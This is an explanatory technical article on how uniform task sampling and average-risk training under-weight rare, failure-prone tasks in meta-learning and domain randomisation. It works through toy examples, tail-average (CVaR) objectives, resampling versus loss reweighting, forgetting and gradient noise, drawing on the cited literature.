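# Why uniform task sampling under-weights rare, failure-prone tasks in meta-learning and domain randomisation

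## Training on a distribution of tasks

Most machine learning fits a model to one problem, such as playing one game or controlling one robot arm. Meta-learning and domain randomisation train a single model on a family of related problems so that it will also work on problems in that family it wasn't trained on. In meta-learning, the model adapts to a new problem using a little data from it before being evaluated. In domain randomisation, the problems are versions of a simulator with different friction, masses or lighting, and engineers often transfer the trained controller to a real machine without further training. Both methods need a rule for choosing training problems, and they usually pick them at random with equal probability.

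Each problem in the family is a *task*. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) defines a task broadly enough to cover both image recognition and robotics. A task consists of a loss function, which scores the model's outputs; a distribution over the first observation; a transition rule, which determines how the next observation depends on the current one and on the model's output; and a length H, the number of steps. For a single prediction, such as a label for a photograph, H is 1. For a robot, the task is a complete control problem, and two tasks may differ in the goal, the physics or both.

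The *task distribution*, p(τ), is the probability distribution over training tasks τ. The *task sampler* is the part of the training loop that draws the tasks for each batch. In the standard algorithms, it follows a fixed rule that does not depend on the model's current performance.

### One step of meta-learning

MAML, a method by Finn and colleagues, searches for starting weights θ from which one or a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn any task in the family. In their simplest test, each task is a sine wave with its own amplitude, between 0.1 and 5.0, and phase, between 0 and π. The model has to reproduce the wave from a handful of points.

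1. The sampler draws a batch of waves.
2. For each wave i, the algorithm takes K = 10 points, measures the error of the current weights on them, and moves a copy of the weights one gradient step: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇ℓᵢ(θ), with step size α = 0.01.
3. The algorithm takes new points from the same wave and scores the adapted copy θᵢ′ on them.
4. It adds up these scores over the batch and changes the original weights so as to lower the sum: θ ← θ − β∇Σℓᵢ(θᵢ′), where β is a second step size and the gradient is with respect to θ.

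The update in step 4 uses the error *after* adaptation. A wave is therefore a hard task if the model still fits it badly after adapting to ten points, and an easy one if those points are enough to correct the fit, however poor the fit was with the starting weights. The procedure for robots is the same, with trial runs in place of points. The algorithm runs the current policy (the learned rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions), adapts it to those runs, and then scores the adapted policy on new runs.

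### One step of domain randomisation

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the common version of domain randomisation. An engineer picks the simulator parameters to vary and gives each one a lower and an upper bound. The bounds form a box with one dimension per parameter. For each episode, the algorithm draws each parameter uniformly from its interval, runs the policy in a simulator with those values and records the run. It then updates the policy by gradient steps to increase the return, the total reward collected in an episode.

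Domain randomisation originally drew every parameter from a broad uniform range that looked reasonable, according to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025). *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which trains a cart to swing up and balance a pole, still draws each parameter uniformly from an interval around its nominal value. Domain randomisation differs from its predecessors in robust control because it redraws the parameters at every episode. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) notes that those earlier methods fixed their set of scenarios at the outset.

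In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomised 95 parameters in simulation to train a robot arm to push a puck across a table. The mass of each link ranged from a quarter of its default to four times its default, the friction of the puck from 0.1 to 5, and the height of the table from 73 to 77 centimetres. Most of these values stayed fixed during each episode, and the policy never received them as input. On the real arm, a network without memory succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials with randomised training and in none of 10 without it. A network with memory, which could infer the physics from the puck's earlier motion, succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials. Randomisation helps, so criticism of uniform sampling concerns how to draw the parameters, not whether to vary them.

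### The shared objective

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the link between the two methods: one can treat every instance of the randomised simulator as a separate task. Both methods then minimise the same quantity, the mean loss over tasks from the task distribution:

J(θ) = E[ ℓ(τ; θ) ], with τ drawn from p(τ).

In MAML, ℓ is the loss after adaptation, and in domain randomisation it is the negated return. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses one notation for both by giving each task a set of adaptation data, which is empty for domain randomisation. A box of parameters contains infinitely many tasks, so nobody can compute J exactly. Training replaces it with the average over a batch of B sampled tasks, (1/B)Σℓ(τᵢ; θ). This is *average-risk training*, also called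 expected or empirical risk minimisation.

The formula combines two choices that are easy to confuse: the distribution p(τ) from which the sampler draws tasks, and the use of a mean over those tasks. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* that standard meta-learning takes this mean by weighting the tasks in a batch equally. A designer could change either choice alone, for instance by keeping a uniform sampler but updating only on the worst tasks in each batch, or by keeping the mean but drawing hard tasks more often. Critics of "uniform sampling" usually mean a uniform p(τ) combined with an equal-weight mean.

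### Three meanings of "uniform"

When parameters are sampled uniformly from a box, each region's share of training equals its share of the box's volume. Mehta and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander with an engine strength between 8 and 20. The weak engines, from 8 to 11, cover a quarter of that range and so get a quarter of the episodes. A corner's share of the volume shrinks quickly as parameters are added. One of their robot arms has eight randomised parameters, and the corner where all eight are in the lowest quarter of their ranges would receive about one episode in 65,000.

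Equal density also depends on the scale of measurement. Peng and colleagues drew masses, damping, friction and controller gains uniformly on a logarithmic scale and the other parameters uniformly on a linear one. For puck friction between 0.1 and 5, a linear scale puts about 18 per cent of episodes below a friction of 1, while a logarithmic scale puts about 59 per cent there. Both can be called uniform, but the logarithmic scale gives slippery pucks about three times as much training. Domain randomisation does not have to be uniform on any scale. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) drew the torso mass of a simulated hopping robot from a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5.

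Uniform sampling from a finite list gives each task an equal share of the training. Finn and colleagues had one set of two tasks, in which a simulated cheetah must run either forwards or backwards, and uniform sampling gives each direction half of the training. The share a condition gets depends on how many entries it has in the list. If a list of driving scenarios has nine entries for dry roads and one for ice, ice gets a tenth of the training, whether real roads are icy one day in ten or one day in a thousand.

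When training data come from a log of past events, uniform sampling reproduces how often each kind of event occurs in the log. Many reinforcement-learning agents learn by replaying stored *transitions*, each of which records an observation, an action, the reward and the next observation. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) defines uniform replay as giving every stored transition the same probability. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) notes that this replays transitions at the frequency with which the agent first experienced them, "regardless of their significance". The Atari-playing agents in that paper's comparison kept the last million transitions and used each about eight times on average. If one in ten thousand stored transitions records a certain kind of event, about one in ten thousand replayed transitions will too.

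"Prioritized Experience Replay" shows how unbalanced a log of experience can be, using a toy problem in which the agent must choose the right one of two actions n times in a row to earn any reward. Random behaviour succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one attempt in a thousand for n = 10, so the log fills up with near-identical failures. Sampling uniformly from a log therefore trains the model on events about as often as they occur in the world. Sampling uniformly over a box of parameter values doesn't preserve those frequencies, and can give a condition far more training than its real frequency would but still less than the model needs.

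### Rare, hard, costly, out of distribution

Discussions of the tasks that uniform sampling neglects often treat four properties as one.

A task is *rare* if it has low probability under a specified distribution. The distribution must be specified because training and deployment conditions can differ, as with the icy road above. A task is *hard* if the current model has a high loss on it, so difficulty depends on both the task and the model, and it changes during training. Mehta and colleagues built a sampler that favours the settings the policy handles worst. On the lunar lander, it concentrated first on strong engines and then, once the policy could handle those, on weak ones. The weak-engine settings were hard but not rare, since they made up a quarter of the box.

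Some hard tasks stay hard regardless of training, so more training on them brings no direct gain. The lander, for example, cannot land with an engine strength below 7.5 when everything else is at its default. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) mentions medical treatments in which no policy can avoid a fatal outcome.

Failing some tasks has *serious consequences*, which the loss function may or may not record. For example, a reward that only counts completed trips treats a collision and a wrong turn as the same failure. *Out-of-distribution* tasks have zero probability under the training distribution. Mehta and colleagues trained a puck-pushing arm with friction and damping between 0.67 and 1.0 times their defaults, then tested it between 0.5 and 0.67 times. Long enough training will eventually include a rare task, but it will never include a puck from the test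 range, even if the draws within the training range are reweighted.

The properties overlap in practice, and the literature doesn't always distinguish them. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues introduces tail tasks with the example of traffic accidents, which are harmful and rare in driving data, but its formal definition of the tail depends only on loss. The loss-based definition is more useful because it makes the tail measurable. Under this definition, *tail tasks* are the fraction of tasks on which the current model does worst.

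### The average over the worst tasks

Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on nine tasks and 21 on a tenth, and all ten are equally likely. Its mean loss is 3. A second model with a loss of 4 on every task has a mean of 4, so average-risk training ranks the first model higher despite its much higher loss on one task. The *worst-10% average*, which is the mean loss over the worst tenth of tasks, reverses the ranking because it is 21 for the first model and 4 for the second. The first model's worst-20% average is 11, the mean of 21 and 1. Widening the tail to include all ten tasks gives the mean of 3 again.

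The general name for this measure is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, and it comes from finance. When losses vary continuously, it equals the average of all losses at or beyond a cut-off. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that this shortcut fails when several outcomes tie, and the ten tasks show why. The cut-off for the worst 20 per cent is a loss of 1, which nine tasks share. Averaging every loss at or above the cut-off gives 3, and averaging those strictly above it gives 21. The correct calculation takes only as much of the tied group as the tail has room for, and it may take part of a task: the worst-15% average is (21 + ½ × 1)/1.5, or about 14.3. An equivalent formula handles ties without any special treatment. For a tail that makes up a share x of the tasks, the average is the smallest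 value, over all numbers c, of

c + (1/x) · E[ max(ℓ − c, 0) ].

With x = 0.2, the minimum is at c = 1, where the mean excess is 20/10 = 2 and the formula gives 1 + 2/0.2 = 11.

The measure captures difficulty, but it excludes out-of-distribution tasks because it takes its probabilities from the task distribution. It reflects the severity of a failure only as far as the loss does. It can also hide a high loss on a very rare task, because it averages that loss with all the others in the worst tenth.

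Papers number the measure's levels in opposite directions. In the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, level 0 gives the mean and a level near 1 gives the worst case, so the worst tenth is level 0.9. For Greenberg and colleagues, level 1 gives the mean and level 0 gives the minimum return, so the worst tenth is level 0.1, as it also is for Rajeswaran and colleagues. Under both conventions, "worst 10%" means the tenth with the highest losses or lowest returns.

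Papers also differ in what they rank. Greenberg and colleagues rank tasks by the policy's expected return on each, which they can estimate by averaging several runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues run the policy once in each sampled simulator and rank the runs, so an unlucky run in an easy simulator can fall in the tail.

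## How sampling probability sets a task's weight in the training objective

Split the task distribution into a rare group of tasks, with probability e, and a common group, with probability 1 − e. If L_r(θ) and L_c(θ) are the mean losses within the two groups, the average-risk objective is

J(θ) = (1 − e) · L_c(θ) + e · L_r(θ).

Gradients add in the same proportions, so the average training step follows

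∇J(θ) = (1 − e) · ∇L_c(θ) + e · ∇L_r(θ).

A group with probability e contributes e times its average gradient to the overall gradient. For reinforcement learning over a continuous range of tasks, Greenberg and colleagues write the gradient as an integral in which each task's gradient is multiplied by its probability density. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) write in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that, for products such as speech recognisers, minority groups "contribute less to the training objective" and so tend to have higher losses.

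The severity of a failure affects the training objective only through the loss function, and that loss is multiplied by the sampling probability e. For a one-in-a-thousand failure to influence training as much as a common one, its loss gradient has to be about a thousand times as large.

### Two tasks and one parameter

Take a model with a single parameter θ. Common tasks make up 99 per cent of the distribution and have loss θ², so 0 is the best value for them. Rare tasks make up the other 1 per cent and have loss (θ − 10)², so their best value is 10. The mean loss is

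0.99 · θ² + 0.01 · (θ − 10)².

Its derivative, 1.98θ + 0.02(θ − 10), is zero at θ = 0.1. At this value, the common loss is 0.01, the rare loss is 98.01 and the mean is 0.99. Training on the common tasks alone would give θ = 0 and a rare loss of 100, so including the rare tasks reduces their loss by less than 2 per cent.

The optimiser has found the true minimum at θ = 0.1, and the rare tasks' high loss affected where that minimum lies. At this point the rare tasks' gradient is −19.8 and the common tasks' gradient is 0.2, so the rare tasks' gradient is 99 times as large in magnitude. But the rare tasks have a weight of 0.01 and the common tasks a weight of 0.99, so the weighted gradients cancel exactly and the parameter stops moving.

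At θ = 0.1, the rare tasks account for 99 per cent of the remaining loss. Anyone who monitored only the mean would be satisfied, because the mean loss is only 0.99, compared with 25 at the compromise θ = 5, where both groups have the same loss. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, recommends reporting performance for groups of conditions as well as the average over the distribution, which would reveal the problem.

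Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, generalise the example to any number of groups. With squared loss, the average-risk solution is the probability-weighted mean of the groups' own best solutions, so a group with 1 per cent of the probability moves the solution 1 per cent of the way towards its own optimum. A rare group can have even less influence under other losses. Hashimoto and colleagues show that with absolute error, the larger of two groups determines the solution completely, however small its majority.

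### When the weights matter

The two tasks conflict because they share the only parameter. Suppose instead that the model receives a label for the current task and has a separate parameter for each task. The objective becomes 0.99θ_c² + 0.01(θ_r − 10)², and its minimum is at θ_c = 0 and θ_r = 10 for any positive weights. The weights then affect only the speed of learning. With gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, the common task's error halves about every 3 steps and the rare task's about every 346 steps.

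Tasks that share parameters can also avoid the conflict if one parameter setting is best for every part of the distribution. Duchi and Namkoong show that average-risk training and its worst-case alternatives then have the same solution. One example is a correctly specified linear model with symmetric, single-peaked noise. A network large enough to fit every training task comes close to this situation, so changing its loss weights may have little lasting effect.

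When tasks conflict and the model lacks the capacity to treat them separately, the resulting compromise doesn't always favour the conditions that matter most in practice. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot, whose parameters are the engineers' best guess. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same drawback of wide parameter ranges and adds that they make learning harder. Uniform sampling gives the small region around the nominal parameters no more weight in the average than any other region of the same size.

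Extra capacity helps only if the policy can distinguish between the tasks. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two systems. The next state is a times the current state plus the control input, and a is either 1.1 or −1.1, so both systems diverge without control. A memoryless linear controller sets the input to k times the current state, which stabilises the system only if |a + k| < 1. For a = 1.1 that requires k between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1 it requires k between 0.1 and 2.1. These ranges don't overlap, so no weighting of the two systems can produce a memoryless linear controller that stabilises both. A controller with one step of memory can stabilise both by setting the input to −0.21 times the previous state.

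*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the value of memory more generally. In its model, each training episode draws an environment uniformly from a finite set without revealing which. The paper compares the policy that performs best on average across the set with a policy built for the real environment, over an episode of H steps. The first policy's shortfall is only of order log³ H if it has memory, the real environment belongs to the set, and any two environments differ clearly somewhere.

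The result also requires that the agent can reach any state from any other in bounded expected time. Otherwise, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. Irreversible accidents violate this condition. If an agent must risk one to find out which environment it is in, its memory may not help.

### A slippery bridge in unknown weather

Greenberg and colleagues built a small navigation problem of this kind, Khazad-Dum. The agent starts at a random point in one corner of a map and has to reach a target quickly. The short route crosses an exposed bridge over an abyss, and a longer route goes around the abyss. Rain makes the bridge slippery by adding random noise to the agent's movements in proportion to the rain's intensity. It also directly lowers the agent's score.

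Each task is one rain intensity. The sampler draws it from an exponential distribution, so light rain is common and heavy rain is rare. The agent observes only its own position, and rain affects it only on the bridge, so it has to step onto the bridge to learn about the weather. Each task lasts four episodes of 32 steps, so what the agent learns from an early crossing can help it later in the same task.

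The risk-neutral agent used VariBAD, a meta-learning method with memory that maximises the mean return. Two risk-averse versions aimed instead to maximise the mean return on the worst 1% of tasks. CVaR-ML updated only on the worst tasks in each batch, and RoML drew hard tasks more often. Over 30 training runs with different random seeds, VariBAD learned to try the short path and occasionally fell, while both risk-averse agents went round. In Greenberg and colleagues' plots of the returns, the risk-averse agents do better on the worst 1% of tasks, and RoML's mean return is competitive with VariBAD's.

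The scoring helps to explain the risk-neutral agent's choice. An agent loses 1/32 of a point for each step it spends far from the target, and an agent that falls loses the same amount for every remaining step of the episode. Apart from rain damage, a fall therefore loses no more points than wandering until time runs out, and many quick crossings can make up for an occasional fall. The risk-averse agents learned from the same reward and still avoided the bridge, so changing the weights altered the behaviour even though the recorded penalty for falling stayed the same.

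RoML's mean return was competitive, which suggests that the two routes had similar average returns. The mean therefore gave little reason to prefer the safe route. This toy experiment has one hidden parameter and draws its tasks from an exponential distribution, so it shows the effect of averaging over tasks, not of drawing them uniformly.

### A randomised policy that did badly on its own training range

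In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) compared domain randomisation, using uniform sampling, with adversarial training. They trained policies for three simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For HalfCheetah, domain randomisation drew a friction multiplier uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9 and a torso-mass multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5. Adversarial training kept the physics fixed and trained one or more opponent policies to disturb the robot's actions. Vinitsky and colleagues then tested every policy on the ranges used to train with domain randomisation. The table gives mean rewards over ten seeds.

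| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 5,659 | 1,182 | 6,336 |
| Domain randomisation | 3,864 | 2,662 | 6,743 |
| One adversary | 5,593 | 1,094 | 6,349 |
| Five adversaries | 6,323 | 2,021 | 6,438 |

On HalfCheetah, a policy trained with domain randomisation scored 32 per cent below one trained without it. The randomised policy did much better at low friction than elsewhere in the range. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which lets a policy sacrifice performance on some parameters to gain more on others.

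That can't be the whole explanation. If training had found the policy with the highest mean over the range, no other policy of the same kind could have beaten it on that mean. The gap between 3,864 and 6,323 shows that training stopped far short of the optimum, which Vinitsky and colleagues partly attribute to optimisation difficulties. When they changed the friction range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. It also had the highest scores on Hopper and Ant. The policies had no memory, so they could not infer the friction from earlier steps.

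The HalfCheetah result better supports the narrower point that equal probability doesn't guarantee equal influence. Low and high friction were equally likely to be sampled, yet the policy ended up specialised for low friction. This can happen because a task's contribution to the expected update is its probability times its gradient, and gradients can differ greatly between tasks.

### Under-weighted relative to what?

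Calling a task under-weighted requires a standard for the right weight. That standard could be the task's share of the expected harm, the amount of training it needs, or its frequency in deployment. These standards can give the same task different weights.

In the earlier list of ten driving scenarios, ice has one entry and so gets a tenth of the training. If real roads are icy one day in a thousand, that is a hundred times the weight ice would get from its frequency in deployment. But if failures are equally likely on ice and on dry roads, and do a thousand times as much harm on ice, then ice accounts for about half of the expected harm and is under-weighted fivefold. If ice also takes 20 times as many episodes to learn as each of the nine dry scenarios, it needs 20 of every 29 episodes, or about 69 per cent of the training.

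If the loss does not match harm, the obvious remedy is to use one that measures harm. When the task probabilities also match deployment, the mean loss equals the expected harm, and average-risk training gives every task the weight needed to minimise expected harm. Someone might still want more weight on the tail because they are averse to very bad outcomes or doubt the probabilities. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) illustrates the aversion with an automated taxi. The direct route through the city centre has the shortest expected journey time, but traffic, signals and pedestrian crossings occasionally combine to make it extremely slow. A taxi company may reasonably prefer a route that is slower on average but more predictable.

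A rare task can get too little training even when it doesn't conflict with other tasks. In the example with separate parameters, the model learned the rare task about a hundred times more slowly than the common one. A longer training run can fix this kind of under-weighting, but it wouldn't move the shared-parameter model from θ = 0.1.

Statisticians usually judge a sample by how closely its proportions match those in deployment. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) defines a data set as biased when its groups appear in significantly different proportions from those in the population. By that definition, uniform sampling from a representative log is unbiased, even if the resulting model handles rare events badly.

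The population can also change in response to the model. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that served two groups of equal size and was at first similarly and highly accurate on both. Users left in proportion to the errors they experienced. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller. Each retraining on the average loss then improved results for the larger group at the smaller group's expense, which drove away more of the smaller group. After 500 rounds, the smaller group supplied almost no data. This feedback loop can occur in a system trained on usage logs if its users can leave, but not in a simulator with fixed parameter ranges.

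### Tail averages as a bounded change of weights

The worst-10% average is usually defined by ranking tasks, but it can be defined equivalently by reweighting them. Rigter and colleagues express the average over the worst (lowest) share x of returns as the lowest expected return under any reweighting that multiplies no outcome's probability density by more than 1/x. For losses, it is the highest expected loss under the same limit. The worst-10% average therefore allows a task's weight to increase up to tenfold, and the worst-1% average up to a hundredfold. Duchi and Namkoong describe the same quantity as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size x.

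*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) shows that for m equally likely items, the mean of the n highest losses is the largest weighted average in which no weight exceeds 1/n. In the earlier example, a model had a loss of 1 on nine tasks and 21 on a tenth. The worst 20 per cent is two of the ten tasks, so n is 2 and no weight may exceed one half. The largest average puts half the weight on the loss of 21 and half on a loss of 1, which gives 11, the same result as the ranking method.

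In the two-task model, the limit determines how far the rare tasks can move θ. Under the worst-10% average, the rare tasks' weight can rise from 0.01 to 0.1, which moves the optimal θ from 0.1 to 1.

| Objective | Largest weight on rare tasks | Best θ | Common loss | Rare loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 98.01 | 0.99 |
| Worst-10% average | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 81 | 1.80 |
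| Worst-5% average | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 4.60 |
| Worst-2% average | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Narrowing the tail below 2 per cent changes nothing further, because the two losses are equal at θ = 5 and no reweighting can raise their average. Duchi and Namkoong prove more generally that, for squared loss, as the tail shrinks, the solution approaches the one that minimises the worst group's expected loss.

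The rise in the mean from 0.99 to 25 reflects two tasks in extreme conflict. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, a regression with five inputs, the effect of one input changed only when that input was in its top 5 per cent. A related family of robust objectives reduced the 90th-percentile loss there and only slightly worsened the average. Full worst-case training tends to worsen the average more. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization in Meta Learning*, judge that it sacrifices too much average performance, and they favour tail averages as a compromise. They model tail training as a game in which one player picks the worst permitted set of tasks and the other updates the model on it, so the task weights change as the model does.

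The limit on reweighting also limits how well rare tasks are protected. Under a worst-1% average, a task with a probability of one in 100,000 can have at most one thousandth of the weight. *DORO* (2021) sets the tail fraction to the share of the smallest group that needs protection, so the designer must know how small that group is. Because the extra weight goes to the tasks with the highest losses, some of it can go to tasks that no policy could solve.

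### Raising the loss weight or the sampling rate

A designer can apply new task weights by scaling up the rare tasks' loss or by drawing those tasks more often. An and colleagues show that both methods give the same expected gradient, but the gradient's variance can be very different.

Suppose the two tasks should have equal weight, which makes the best θ 5. If the sampler still draws the rare task 1 per cent of the time, the rare task's loss must be multiplied by 50 and the common task's by about 0.505. With one task per update, the gradient at θ = 5 is then about 5 for the common task and −500 for the rare one. Over many draws these average to zero, but with a step size of 0.1, a single rare draw moves θ from 5 to 55. If the sampler instead draws each task half the time, no multipliers are needed, the gradient at θ = 5 is 10 or −10, and a single update moves θ by only 1.

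Smaller steps would stabilise training with loss weights but slow learning. An and colleagues derive limits on the step size for a loss with two minima, one for each group. When the groups should count almost equally but appear in the data in a ratio of 99 to 1, their conditions give a largest stable step size near the under-sampled group's minimum of about 0.04 with loss weights and about 2 with resampling. In their simulation, the under-sampled group made up 10 per cent of the data but should have counted for 60 per cent. A run with loss weights began beside the better minimum but moved to the worse one within a few steps, while a run with resampling began further away and settled near the better one.

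One way to train on the tail is to draw tasks as usual and discard all but the worst 5 per cent, but this wastes most of each batch. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing the tail tasks directly cuts the variance of the gradient estimate to at most a twentieth of what it is with this method, provided the designer knows exactly which tasks are in the tail.

Sampling rare tasks more often works best when a simulator can generate new ones. A log contains a fixed number of rare tasks, so sampling them more often repeats the same examples and risks overfitting.

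A higher sampling rate doesn't have to change the objective. If the sampler draws rare tasks half the time, the designer can multiply their loss by 0.02 and the loss on common tasks by 1.98. The rare tasks then appear 50 times as often, but their weight in the objective is still 1 per cent and the best θ is still 0.1.

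## Why equal sampling gives hard tasks too little training

The two-task model in the last section reached its minimum, and the rare tasks' low weight determined where that minimum lay. Real training stops after a fixed number of episodes, often well before it reaches a minimum. A hard task can then be learned poorly even if the objective weights it correctly, because the sampler supplied too little data for it.

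### Long gaps between appearances

Suppose a type of task has a probability of 0.001 and the sampler draws 20 tasks for each batch. The chance that a batch contains at least one such task is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent, so the task appears in roughly one batch in 50. The gaps between appearances are irregular, and about 2 per cent last longer than 200 batches. When the task does appear, it makes up a twentieth of its batch, which is 50 times its share of the distribution. It therefore affects the weights through occasional large updates, and only other tasks change them in between.

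These bursts average out to the correct weight, but the model may forget the task between them. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, describe each pattern in the training data by a single number w, the strength with which the model has learned it, where 1 is full strength. If the pattern appears in a training step, w moves a fraction η of the remaining distance towards 1. Then, whether or not the pattern appeared, w shrinks by a fraction d, the forgetting rate. For a pattern that appears with probability p, the expected strength settles at

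w* = (1 − d)ηp / (d + (1 − d)ηp).

With η = 0.1 and d = 0.001, a pattern that appears in half of all steps settles at 98 per cent of full strength, one that appears in 1 per cent of steps at about 50 per cent, and one that appears in 0.1 per cent of steps at about 9 per cent. Longer training doesn't raise these figures, because they are the levels at which learning and forgetting balance.

In the last section, a model with separate parameters eventually learned a rare task perfectly at any positive weight. That result holds only if nothing degrades those parameters between visits. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can degrade them. It amounts to adding a penalty on large weights to the objective, and a rare task's small gradient counteracts that penalty only weakly. Interference can also degrade them, when updates for other tasks overwrite weights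 that the rare task needs. A constant forgetting rate describes interference less accurately than it describes weight decay, because interference depends on what the other tasks are.

Gao and colleagues also analyse a linear model with shared parameters, in which retention depends on how strongly the whole data set reinforces a direction in the weights, not on how often any one pattern appears. Common tasks therefore give practice for a rare task that relies on the same skills. For example, driving on dry roads would maintain the lane-keeping needed on ice, but it would do little for recovering from a skid.

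Repetition doesn't always make up for a small share of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the mix, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the biographical facts, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. In shorter runs, recall began to improve steadily only when their share exceeded 30 per cent.

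Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. They argue that a small model reduces its total loss most by storing patterns from the web text, until the biographies are frequent enough that storing them reduces the loss more. Keeping only a random subset of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often, made the model memorise more biographies in total. So the failure came from the weighting, as in the last section, though it looked like a lack of training.

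### Slow learning without any gaps

Very large batches would close the gaps, but the model would still learn rare tasks slowly. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) show this with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole data set at every step and so has no sampling noise. Their simplest model has a separate parameter for each class of data, as in the earlier example. After t steps of size α, a class with frequency π has a fraction (1 − απ)ᵗ of its initial error left. A larger step size would speed up learning on the rare classes but make training unstable on the common ones.

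Their experiment with handwritten digits shows the effect in a neural network. They took the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, so that each group made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients, made progress on both groups.

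Adam therefore removes much of the slowdown when other tasks barely affect the parameters that rare tasks use. It can't do so when the tasks share a parameter, because it rescales their combined gradient. In the earlier two-task example, that gradient is zero at θ = 0.1, and rescaling it leaves it at zero.

The last part of the error can be slow to remove. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a simple next-word predictor trained on text in which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. With a vocabulary of d words, the number of gradient-descent steps needed to cut the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value grows as d to the power 1 − ε. The steps needed to halve the excess loss therefore grow with the square root of the vocabulary size, while those needed to cut it to a tenth grow almost in proportion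 to the vocabulary size.

### Noise that hides the rare signal

The gradient is also noisy with batches of ordinary size. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyse a case in which only rare, critical events provide useful information. Let Y be the gradient from one sample and μ its mean, which training estimates by averaging n samples. Critical events occur with probability p. Liu and Feng assume that gradients from all other events average to zero, so μ comes entirely from the critical events.

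Under this assumption, replacing every ordinary sample's gradient with zero leaves the mean unchanged, and Liu and Feng prove that it never increases the variance. If the squared gradient is also unrelated to whether a sample is critical, the original variance is at least 1/p times the variance after the replacement. They define rarity as r = −log₁₀ p, which makes the factor 10ʳ, and describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. When an event is ten times less likely, the factor is ten times larger.

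Suppose each ordinary sample has a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal chance, each critical sample has a gradient of +1, and the probability p that a sample is critical is 0.0001. The mean gradient is then 0.0001, while the standard deviation of a single gradient is about 1. Averaging n samples divides the standard deviation by √n, so the typical error shrinks to the size of the mean only after 100 million samples. Setting the ordinary gradients to zero reduces this to 10,000 samples.

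The variance of the original estimate in this example is about 1 for any small p, so rarity makes learning harder by shrinking the mean, not by increasing the noise. Liu and Feng's statement about exponential growth requires the variance from critical events alone to stay roughly constant as they become rarer, but here it falls in proportion to p. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore the better measure. Liu and Feng (2022) identify this ratio as a further difficulty in an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

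Removing the ordinary gradients still leaves the randomness in how many critical events the sample contains. That number has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the relative error of the estimated frequency is

√((1 − p) / (np)).

At p = 0.0001, this is 100 per cent with 10,000 samples, 10 per cent with a million and 1 per cent with 100 million. A set of 10,000 samples has a 37 per cent chance of containing no critical event. The same formula applies to failure rates estimated from tests, such as the accident rate in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, which is the number of accidents divided by the number of tests.

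Training doesn't need an accurate gradient at every step, because errors from many small steps partly cancel. But a fixed budget limits the number of steps over which they can cancel. A larger step size uses the budget faster and adds more noise to the weights.

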